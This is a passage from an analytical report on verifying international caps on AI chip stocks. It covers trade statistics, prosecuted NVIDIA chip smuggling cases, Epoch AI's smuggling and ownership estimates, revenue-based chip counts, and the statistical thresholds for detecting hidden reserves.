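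Governments can also stop publishing trade data, as Russia did with its detailed figures after Western countries imposed sanctions in 2022. Analysts can still add up the exports that other countries report to such a state, but they can't compare the total with the state's own import figures. Many governments leave military goods out of their statistics, so a defense ministry might import AI servers without adding to any published total.

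A cap on chips would probably make mirror statistics less useful. The gap between Malaysia and China is visible because China recorded imports that it had little reason to conceal. Under a cap, a state with a hidden reserve would want to keep such imports out of its records, and if the smuggler had also concealed the export, both figures would be zero and there would be no gap. The verifier could still compare the servers that enter Malaysia, the transit country, with those that leave it or are running there, but this would require repeating the Megaspeed inventory for every large importer in the country.

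## Documented smuggling routes and how they were found

Trade statistics can show that servers are missing from one country's figures, but they rarely show who moved them. Criminal cases do, because prosecutors have to identify buyers, dates and routes. Most public cases concern NVIDIA chips that smugglers sent, or allegedly sent, to China.

### The usual route

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) finds the same steps in four American prosecutions. A front company buys the hardware legally from an American supplier. The paperwork names a customer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia redirects the shipment to China.

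A front company may never have done its stated business. In a Tampa, Florida, case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a real estate firm that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The chips allegedly traveled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). Transit countries were useful to smugglers because sales to them often needed no license. In a Los Angeles case, the shipments left the United States labeled for Malaysia or Singapore, with papers that looked valid.

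Smugglers may also relabel the goods before export. Finally, a reseller in China finds a customer, often openly, because selling restricted chips is legal there.

### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

The largest case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw and Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for the firm's own use. It also alleges that Willy Sun, a contractor, acted as broker and fixer, and that Supermicro delivered the servers through Taiwan before a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

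Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, which is 1.4 times the reserve in the running example. The only amount that prosecutors explicitly say went to China is $510 million of servers, between late April and mid-May 2025. But the indictment says that most of Company-1's servers ended up there, so Epoch AI assumes that the total was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. If the $510 million of servers had the same mix of chips as the rest, about 29,000 H100e went to China in roughly three weeks.

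As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team stopped some shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it bought.

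In August 2025, the compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that inspectors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. Even if they had all been real, at eight chips per server they would have held about 17,000 chips, roughly a fifth of what Epoch AI thinks Company-1 bought.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December 2025. According to the indictment, Sun and another broker prepared for it by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at Company-1's law firm while answering the inspectors' questions.

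Replica servers can fool an inspector who opens boxes and reads serial numbers. Switching on a random sample of servers would be a much better test. If every server is fake, testing one is enough to find a fake. If 10 percent of a large stock is fake, a sample of 29 servers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one fake.

An auditor could also have checked the false leases by asking the local utility whether any of the leased buildings had a connection large enough for 80,000 chips. At the H100's 1.275 kW per chip, that many would need about 100 MW of IT power, and many of Company-1's chips were newer models that draw more.

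The Justice Department didn't explain in its announcement how investigators first learned of the scheme. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) dates its start to around October 2023, while *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) puts it around 2024. The scheme therefore began about two years or more before the charges became public on March 19, 2026, but the government knew about it earlier. Epoch AI notes a long gap between an official hold on shipments to Company-1 and the public indictment.

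Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. His plea supports the government's account but does not prove the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty (Fortune (2026)), or Chang, who remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026)), and its chief executive says the three men deceived the company.

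### Forty pallets in New Jersey

Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston investigation, shows more clearly how agents found smuggled chips. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, describes a network that allegedly began exporting NVIDIA hardware to China by November 2023, the month the United States tightened its chip controls.

On May 10, 2025, agents who were already investigating the network interviewed a representative of an American logistics company. The representative told them about 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more on the way. The company's orders for this client listed the number, weight and size of the pallets, but not the usual description of the contents. The representative had watched the client's "engineers" open some boxes and had photographs of the NVIDIA products inside.

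An undercover agent visited two days later and saw two workers covering NVIDIA labels with stickers for "SANDKYAN", a brand that apparently doesn't exist. The outer boxes said "Adapter Group". Agents seized the goods, worth about $30 million, or 1 percent of the cost of the example reserve.

The people waiting for the shipment thought the undercover agent had stolen it and offered $1 million for its return. Before paying, they sent six inspectors with an inventory that listed, among other things, 91 boards with NVIDIA's H200 chips. The inspectors opened every box and checked the contents. The offer and the inspection gave the agents names, a payment to trace and the smugglers' own description of the cargo.

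Export records also contained clues, but agents seem to have found them only after the tip. When they searched the filings of a New York shipping company that handled the goods, they found exports of "adapter" products going back to March 12. The destination was an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, and the field for the export-control number was blank. The supposed exporter's Colorado address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the exporter. These filings had been in the government's database for two months. Blank fields and vague descriptions are probably common, so without the tip an analyst would have had to sort through many innocent filings.

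The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that, in a related case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to court documents, their exports and attempted exports totaled at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China allegedly helped pay for them. The announcement also covers charges against two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong.

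### Charges, pleas and seizures

Most of what these cases describe is still unproved, and the amounts measure different things.

| Case | Amount | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro and Company-1 | $2.5 billion bought, $510 million explicitly said to have gone to China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty |
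| Yuan and Gong | About $30 million detained in New Jersey | Charged in late 2025 |
| Los Angeles area | More than $300 million | One arrest on a three-count indictment, October 2026 |
| Thailand order | About $170 million attempted | Three people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | About 400 older A100 chips | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Geng and Yang, California | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged |
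| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly entered China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| Malaysian airport | 30 servers worth $12.2 million | Goods seized, investigation open |

The Los Angeles figures come from the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), and the Tampa charges from its *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that the nine people indicted in Taiwan include an NVIDIA senior manager and two Supermicro employees. According to EconoTimes, the American prosecutions had produced some judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence by December 2026.

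Faisal's total of $974 million appears to count only the $510 million from the Supermicro case, since adding the $300 million from Los Angeles and the $160 million from Houston gives $970 million. Counting everything that Company-1 bought would roughly triple the total.

### What exposed them

The Thailand order is the clearest example of sellers reporting a suspected scheme. According to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026), three defendants tried to buy restricted chips from a California company for shipment to China through Thailand. The Daily Signal reports that from May 2023 they tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips. NVIDIA and Supermicro tipped off federal law enforcement, and by February 2024 the purchases appeared to have fallen through. Supermicro also appears as the supplier in a much larger scheme.

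On October 15, 2026, a customs inspection at Malaysia's main airport led to the seizure of 30 AI servers declared as electric components, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. The servers had arrived from one Asian country and were about to leave for another without a permit. Officials link them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June that ended with the seizure of 72 servers. Both seizures took place in the airport's free trade zone, where goods can be missing from trade statistics.

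Moving the example reserve's 12,500 servers in lots of 30 would take about 417 shipments. If customs officers had an independent 1 percent chance of catching each shipment, the chance of at least one seizure would be 98 percent. But a seizure would reveal only 30 servers, and a state could avoid customs by using military aircraft.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought were at high risk of diversion. People handling diverted servers had learned to search for the trackers. A tracker can show where a shipment goes, but agents have to suspect the shipment before they place one.

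| Means of discovery | Example | What it contributed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's tip | Thailand order | Exposed an attempted purchase | The attempt failed within nine months, and charges followed two years later |
| Informant | New Jersey warehouse | Gave the location and contents of 40 pallets | About 18 months after the network's alleged start |
| Inspection of stock | Company-1 | Replicas deceived the auditors | August 2025, well over a year after the purchases began |
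| Tracker | Selected server shipments | Can show the real destination | During transport |
| Bank records | Hao Global | Linked purchases to money from China | Within about a year of the first exports |
| Customs check | Malaysian airport | Stopped 30 servers | In transit |
| Journalism | Chinese resellers | Revealed vendors, prices and order sizes | Within months in the best case |

Cases often combine several types of evidence. For example, investigators traced more than 20 shipments and many payments in the case of Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang (Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese nationals arrested in the U.S. over GPU smuggling*). Journalists mostly studied the Chinese end of the trade. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smugglers had moved over $1 billion worth of chips since April.

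As far as public accounts show, neither power nor heat data helped expose any of these schemes. This is weak evidence against those methods, because prosecutors can prove an illegal export without finding the data center, and American agents have no access to Chinese meters. But it suggests that when chips come from a foreign supplier, the purchase is easier to discover than the place where they run.

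### Estimating the smuggling that nobody caught

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of total smuggling uses two models. The diversion model counts chips that disappeared from legal supply chains, and the resale model estimates how many reached buyers through China's gray market. Since nearly every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold, the two results should roughly agree.

*Diversion.* Epoch AI lists cases with about 282,000 H100e in total. Supermicro accounts for half of this and Megaspeed, the Singaporean firm whose imports exceeded NVIDIA's count of its chips, for another 39 percent. The model discounts the list because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up for cases that nobody detected:

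$$\text{total smuggled} = \frac{\text{alleged diversion} \times \text{share that really reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}.$$

Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from zero to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips may have gone to China, and that reporting in general is about 80 percent accurate. Taking the middle of each range gives roughly 150,000 H100e of detected smuggling. The total smuggled would then be 1.5 million H100e if 10 percent was detected, 600,000 if 25 percent was, and 250,000 if 60 percent was.

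Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text has 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25 percent, and a note has 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent. The note is probably what the model uses. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, as Epoch AI's vendor numbers do, its median is the square root of the product of the two ends:

$$\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.60} = 24.5\%, \qquad \sqrt{0.10 \times 0.80} = 28.3\%.$$

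Only the narrower range gives the stated median. The detection rate is an informed guess, based partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects the rate to be higher for chips than for some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

The resale model multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle values, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, give 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such vendors, which raises the total to 144,000. The full simulation tends to give higher totals because a few very large vendors can add many chips. For the months in 2025 when the United States restricted the H20,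 a weaker chip NVIDIA had designed for China, Epoch AI also allows for vendors selling at rates of up to 40,000 chips a year.

The diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale model gives a median of 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Combining the two, with more weight on diversion, gives a median of 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million). The combined median is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 6.6 times the example reserve.

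The combined interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, which narrows the interval as long as the models' errors are largely unrelated. But several cases appear in both models, and some of the chips the Financial Times saw on sale may have come from Supermicro's servers. If journalists and prosecutors both overlook the same kind of smuggler, both estimates will be too low.

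Epoch AI compares its result with two earlier estimates. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the estimate for 2024. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria used their work to make one for 2025.

| Median estimate | CNAS (2024), ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
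| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The yearly medians don't add up to the totals because the distributions are skewed. Epoch AI counts 23 percent more chips than CNAS but 47 percent more H100e, so about half of the difference comes from assuming faster chips. It estimates that 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with CNAS's 67 percent, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were the newer B200s and B300s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times both support the view that newer chips made up a large share.

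The three estimates agree within their wide intervals, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

### Smugglers and secretive states

If the allegations are true, Company-1 alone acquired more than 100,000 H100e in about two years, even though its supplier repeatedly questioned the orders. A cap on chips could fail in the same way. Late discovery would then do more harm than it does in a smuggling case, which prosecutors can still bring two years later, because a state could have finished several large training runs by that time.

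A state's hidden reserve would in some ways be harder to find than commercial smuggling. Smugglers have to find customers, so they post offers, quote prices and talk to people who may be reporters. Their customers want to use the chips immediately. A state building a reserve does not need to advertise and can leave the chips in a warehouse. It can also use its own intelligence officers as buyers and protect them from prosecution. Epoch AI's 25 percent detection rate is therefore probably too high for such a state, even if it is right for commercial smugglers.

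The estimates couldn't reveal one extra reserve anyway. The 90 percent interval is 1.3 million H100e wide, enough for 13 of the example reserves.

A treaty could give inspectors some advantages that American agents lack. Until recently, selling servers to a Malaysian company was legal and nobody had to report where the servers went next. A treaty could require a report for every transfer and let inspectors switch on the servers they count. It would help much less with chips that a state makes at home or bought before the treaty.

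### New licenses for transit countries

EconoTimes reports that on November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced license requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The requirements are meant to close part of the usual smuggling route. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

Shipments like those in the Los Angeles case would now need a license unless the buyer qualified for the exemption. The applicant would have to name a buyer and destination before the chips left, and the government could compare those details with the results of a later inspection. But applicants can lie, as Company-1 allegedly did to Supermicro.

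The exemption may also be a weak point, because Hao Global and Janford Realtor were both American companies. A smuggler could try to use a similar front, depending on how strictly the Commerce Department checks a company's headquarters. Smugglers could also send chips through countries that are not on the list. The trade documents C4ADS studied already show restricted chips reaching China through Vietnam and India.

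## Checking vendor revenue and capital spending against declared holdings

A license application covers one shipment. A verifier can also work with totals, and compare all the chips that sellers have delivered to a country or company with the chips it has declared:

$$\text{unaccounted remainder} = \text{chips sold} - \text{declared holdings} - \text{in transit} - \text{in sellers' stock} - \text{scrapped or returned}.$$

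Suppose sellers have shipped 1,000,000 H100e to a country that declares 850,000. Of the other 150,000, 30,000 are in transit, 15,000 are still with server makers and distributors, and owners have scrapped or returned 5,000. That leaves 100,000 H100e unaccounted for, the size of the reserve in the running example.

| Term | Where the figure comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Sellers' accounts, or factory records of components | Accounts give dollars, and prices are mostly secret |
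| Declared holdings | The register under the agreement | Late, false or duplicate entries |
| In transit | Freight and customs records | Deliveries straddle the reporting date |
| In sellers' stock | Inventories of server makers and distributors | The chip maker books a sale before the final customer has the chip |
| Scrapped or returned | Disposal and warranty records | An owner reports a working chip as scrap |

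The last term should be small at present, because old chips are still valuable. NVIDIA told investors in November 2026 that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price (Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026)). A state that claimed to have scrapped thousands of H100s in that market would need to explain why.

### From revenue to chips

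Chip makers publish their revenue every quarter but rarely say how many chips they sold. The usual way around this is

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{data center revenue} - \text{networking and services}}{\text{average price per chip}}.$$

NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. A year earlier, networking made up $8.19 billion of the $51.21 billion total, or 16 percent, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. If that share hasn't changed, about $90.4 billion of the latest quarter's revenue came from computing.

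Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that roughly $20 billion of the revenue came from Vera Rubin systems. NVIDIA gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for these systems (Blackwood 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so the calculation below assumes $60,000 per Rubin chip. It also treats the whole $20 billion as computing revenue.

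There is better evidence for the previous generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI cites a report that Google ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, which is $37,500 each. The GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 cost about $44,900 each, though that price probably includes a server maker's margin. Taking $40,000 for everything except Rubin gives

$$\frac{\$70.4\ \text{billion}}{\$40{,}000} + \frac{\$20\ \text{billion}}{\$60{,}000} \approx 1.76\ \text{million} + 0.33\ \text{million} \approx 2.1\ \text{million chips}.$$

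At 2.3 H100e per Blackwell chip and almost nine per Rubin chip, that is about 7 million H100e in a single quarter.

| Assumption changed | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 million | 7.0 million |
| Networking is 20 percent of revenue | 2.0 million | 6.7 million |
| Blackwell chips cost $37,500 | 2.2 million | 7.3 million |
| Blackwell chips cost $45,000 | 1.9 million | 6.5 million |
| Rubin chips cost $50,000 | 2.2 million | 7.6 million |
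| Rubin chips cost $70,000 | 2.0 million | 6.6 million |

All of these alternatives are plausible, and even the one with the smallest effect changes the total by about 250,000 H100e, or 2.5 times the example reserve. The calculation also ignores NVIDIA's sales of CPUs, which customers including Meta and OpenAI have started to buy.

The method produces sensible totals. For the same quarter of 2025, when the split between computing and networking revenue is known, dividing the $43.03 billion in computing revenue by $37,500 per chip gives 1.15 million chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.5 million NVIDIA chips for all of 2025 averages 1.13 million a quarter. The close match is partly luck, since sales grew during the year and NVIDIA was also selling cheaper models.

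The choice of unit can cause as large an error as a wrong price. A Rubin chip counts as almost nine H100e at the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses, but four at the 16-bit speed in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If a verifier counted the quarter's 333,000 Rubin chips in 8-bit units and their owners declared them in 16-bit units, 1.6 million H100e would appear to be missing even though the owners had declared every chip.

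Vendor sales and declared holdings can also differ because of timing. NVIDIA sells seven million H100e a quarter, or about 77,000 a day, which equals the whole example reserve every 31 hours. If a chip spends two weeks between the factory and its final owner, around a million H100e are in transit at any time. The draft treaty's parties would update their registers every 90 days, so the declared total could miss an entire quarter's sales. A cap would presumably slow production and reduce this problem, but the first inventory would take place while chips were still selling at roughly today's pace.

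A verifier also has to trust the accounts. US securities regulators are investigating NVIDIA's accounting practices, according to American press reports relayed in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage, its precise focus is unknown, and it may end without charges. Even honest accounts are written for investors rather than verifiers. The example reserve cost about $3 billion, or 3 percent of one quarter's data center revenue, and investors usually don't need to know exactly which customer paid it.

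NVIDIA divides its customers into two broad groups. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts sales to "hyperscale" customers, the giant cloud companies, at $60.1 billion, and sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises at $47.5 billion. Sales to the second group almost tripled in a year. A buyer trying to hide a $3 billion purchase would probably do so in the second group, because it includes a large number of less familiar names.

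### From capital spending to chips

Buyers publish accounts as well. Their capital spending covers land, buildings and power equipment along with computers, so the verifier has to narrow it down in two steps:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{capital spending} \times \text{share spent on servers} \times \text{share of that spent on chips}}{\text{price per chip}}.$$

Microsoft's capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion. If 60 percent of that went to servers and 55 percent of the server spending went to AI chips, the company spent $36 billion on chips and got about 970,000 of them at $37,500 each. If the shares were 55 and 50 percent, it got about 810,000, or 160,000 fewer. All four percentages are assumptions, because the big cloud companies don't publish either share.

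Epoch AI estimates chip purchases mostly from the seller's revenue. It starts with NVIDIA's statements that its top four or five customers account for about half of data center revenue, and divides that half among them using analysts' estimates. It then checks whether the implied purchases are plausible given each company's total capital spending. The last column below does the same using about $200 billion for NVIDIA's data center revenue in 2025, a figure that follows from Epoch AI's remark that $10 billion was about 5 percent of it.

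| Company | Capital spending, 2025 | Estimated share of NVIDIA's data center revenue | NVIDIA purchases as a share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $110 billion | 21% | 38% |
| Google | About $90 billion | 9% | 20% |
| Meta | $72 billion | 13% | 36% |
| Oracle | About $35 billion | 7–8% | 40–46% |

This check has already led to one correction. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11 percent in 2024. If it had stayed there, the portion of Meta's spending that went to NVIDIA would have fallen in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to 13 percent.

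But when Epoch AI sketched a model that estimates chip purchases directly from capital spending, it got 11 percent for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft, compared with the 13 and 21 percent it finally used. Epoch AI considers the two sets of figures consistent, and they are close enough for a study of the industry. For a verifier, though, the differences add up to five percentage points, or $10 billion. After subtracting 16 percent for networking, that would buy about 220,000 chips, or 500,000 H100e if they were all Blackwells. The gap is this large even though Meta and Microsoft are two of the best-documented buyers in the world.

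### Why the two sides disagree

Oracle rents its data center buildings, so the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment. A company that owns its buildings spends a larger share on concrete and transformers. Applying Oracle's ratio to that company would overestimate its chips, and applying that company's ratio to Oracle would underestimate Oracle's.

Many companies also rent chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers don't own the chips they train and run models on, and in September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates of who uses the chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). An agreement therefore has to specify who declares a rented chip. If the owner and the tenant both declare the same 100,000 chips, the double count offsets a hidden reserve of 100,000, leaving a balance of zero.

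Prepayments can make the money and the chips show up in different quarters, because a buyer may pay a deposit months before delivery, while the seller normally records revenue when it delivers. NVIDIA's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, more than three times that quarter's revenue. These commitments are for chips and parts that mostly don't exist yet, so a verifier has to leave them out of the chip count.

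*Server makers' margins.* NVIDIA often sells to server manufacturers and distributors, who add other components and a markup, so the final buyer's accounts show a higher price than NVIDIA received. Spending of $10 billion buys 267,000 chips at $37,500 each but only 223,000 at Megaspeed's import price. Using the lower price for a buyer who paid the higher one would therefore overstate its purchases by 44,000 chips. Large buyers also pay less than small ones, which Epoch AI allows for.

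In-house chips cause the biggest discrepancy. Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom and installs them in its own data centers, so they have no selling price and don't count as sales. Google holds around a quarter of all the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is TPUs (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*). Adding up only NVIDIA's and AMD's sales would miss these TPUs, which make up nearly a fifth of the world's capacity.

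Epoch AI uses Broadcom's disclosures to estimate that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, counting only the chips. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. That was reasonable while neither company sold its chips, but Broadcom has planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips because it thinks their numbers are much smaller.

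### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's ownership data, first published in April 2026, are the closest public equivalent of the balance. Koopmanschap and Barten give the totals from an early version of the data.

| Owner | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

Koopmanschap and Barten present these figures as numbers of chips, but they are more likely in H100e. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, gives the world's capacity as 20 million H100e, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had put it at more than 15 million H100e a few months earlier. The Chinese figure also fits better in H100e. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to 1.12 million gives 1.78 million. The smuggled share is then 37 percent, close to Epoch AI's own figure of about a third.

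The world probably had fewer than 20 million NVIDIA-class chips. The number of physical chips in any gap in declared holdings depends on the chip model. A gap of one million H100 equivalents (H100e) could be a million H100s, 430,000 B200s or 110,000 Rubin chips.

The "other" group consists of smaller known companies and unknown owners, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of it, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

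Epoch AI assigned the 15.7 million H100e to owners by dividing NVIDIA's estimated sales according to each company's estimated share of revenue. It didn't trace the chips themselves. If Microsoft's true share is one percentage point lower than Epoch AI estimates, someone else owns the difference, and the data don't show who. A hidden reserve could therefore be among the 15.7 million as easily as in the remainder. The ownership data also don't track smuggling to mainland China, so servers that went there through a Southeast Asian front company are probably still counted under "other".

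The total is also out of date. NVIDIA's data center revenue in the quarter before the latest one was $89 billion (NVIDIA). Under the same assumptions as before, and counting all of that revenue as Blackwell sales, this adds 4.3 million H100e. Adding the latest quarter's 7 million brings the world's stock to over 31 million H100e, before adding any sales by other chip makers.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may also be unknown. Epoch AI's coverage of data center sites has grown from 15 percent of the world's capacity to an estimated 46 percent (range 30 to 79 percent). If the world's stock is 31 million H100e, between 6.5 and 22 million are at sites Epoch AI hasn't identified. Presumably, nearly all of these chips belong to ordinary companies.

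### Estimates of China's total

China is the hardest large country to check this way, because foreign sellers' accounts cover only part of its supply. NVIDIA's forecasts now assume no revenue from computing equipment for Chinese data centers. Epoch AI bases its figure of 1.12 million on NVIDIA's past legal sales, including the weaker models it made for China, and on Huawei's production. The figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips from China's smaller designers.

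ChinaTalk published two estimates on consecutive days, and the authors didn't compare numbers until both had finished. Zakaria worked from supply, adding up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and the capacity Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, and got 2.7 million H100e.

His colleague Nick started from the work that China's AI systems do. Answering requests takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. The largest single part, at 50,000, is business customers' use of AI models, which he put at 40 percent of the American level. He is least sure of the 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems. Chips that serve requests are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so China needs

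$$\frac{237{,}000}{0.55} \approx 431{,}000\ \text{H100e}$$

for this work.

Training comes on top. The starting point is a run that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed, of 2.8 million chip-hours, which he raised by half because he thinks Chinese developers understate their computing. Extending this to five large developers, ten medium ones and several state bodies gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80 percent utilization supplies 2,336 hours per chip, so

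$$\frac{298\ \text{million}}{2{,}336} \approx 128{,}000\ \text{H100e}.$$

ChinaTalk divides this sum, 558,000 H100e, by 20 percent, the assumed share of China's chips in use, to get a total of 2.8 million. The total would be 1.9 million if the share were 30 percent and 5.6 million if it were 10 percent.

The last step seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting between requests or between training runs. If 20 percent is the share of chips at work, the total is the computing in progress (237,000 for requests plus 34,000 for training, averaged over the year) divided by 0.2, or 1.36 million H100e. With 10 to 30 percent at work, the range is 0.9 to 2.7 million. The close agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates would then be a coincidence.

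| Estimate | H100e | Includes smuggled chips | Includes chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ownership data | 1.12 million | No | No |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's smuggling median | 1.78 million | Yes | No |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | 2.7 million | Yes | Yes |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | 2.8 million | Yes | Yes |
| ChinaTalk, from demand, idle time counted once | 1.36 million | Yes | Yes |

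Much of the disagreement is about what to count. When a Chinese company runs a model on rented chips in Malaysia, it adds to China's demand, but the chips are not in China and their owner may be Singaporean. For a cap on the chips a country holds, ChinaTalk's figures are probably too high for this reason, and Epoch AI's figure is too low because of smuggling.

Estimates based on demand also go out of date quickly. ChinaTalk calculated that if the work of answering requests grew fivefold in 2026, in line with world trends, China would need about 11 million H100e by year's end. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 880,000 H100e, and smuggling adds at most hundreds of thousands more. If demand has grown that fast, busier chips, more efficient models or capacity rented abroad must have met most of the growth. A count of workloads can't easily distinguish these from a hidden stockpile being put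 to use.

### How large a gap would stand out

A remainder above zero doesn't by itself prove that chips are hidden, because every term in the calculation has some error. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when measuring the uranium or plutonium going through a plant. They call the difference between the recorded and measured amounts "material unaccounted for" and set an alarm level that depends on how accurately they can measure.

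Suppose the combined standard error of the balance is σ and the errors follow a normal distribution. To keep false alarms to 5 percent when nothing is missing, the verifier raises an alarm only if the remainder exceeds 1.645σ. If the amount really missing is exactly 1.645σ, the measured remainder falls below the alarm level half the time. For the alarm to go off in 95 percent of cases, the missing amount must be another 1.645σ higher:

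$$\text{smallest detectable amount} = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\sigma \approx 3.3\,\sigma.$$

Detecting 100,000 H100e therefore requires a standard error of about 30,000. That is 0.15 percent of a stock of 20 million, or 0.1 percent of the 31 million that the world may have now.

| Standard error in a stock of 20 million H100e | Smallest amount detectable | Example reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 million | 66 |
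| 5% | 3.3 million | 33 |
| 1% | 660,000 | 6.6 |
| 0.15% | 100,000 | 1 |

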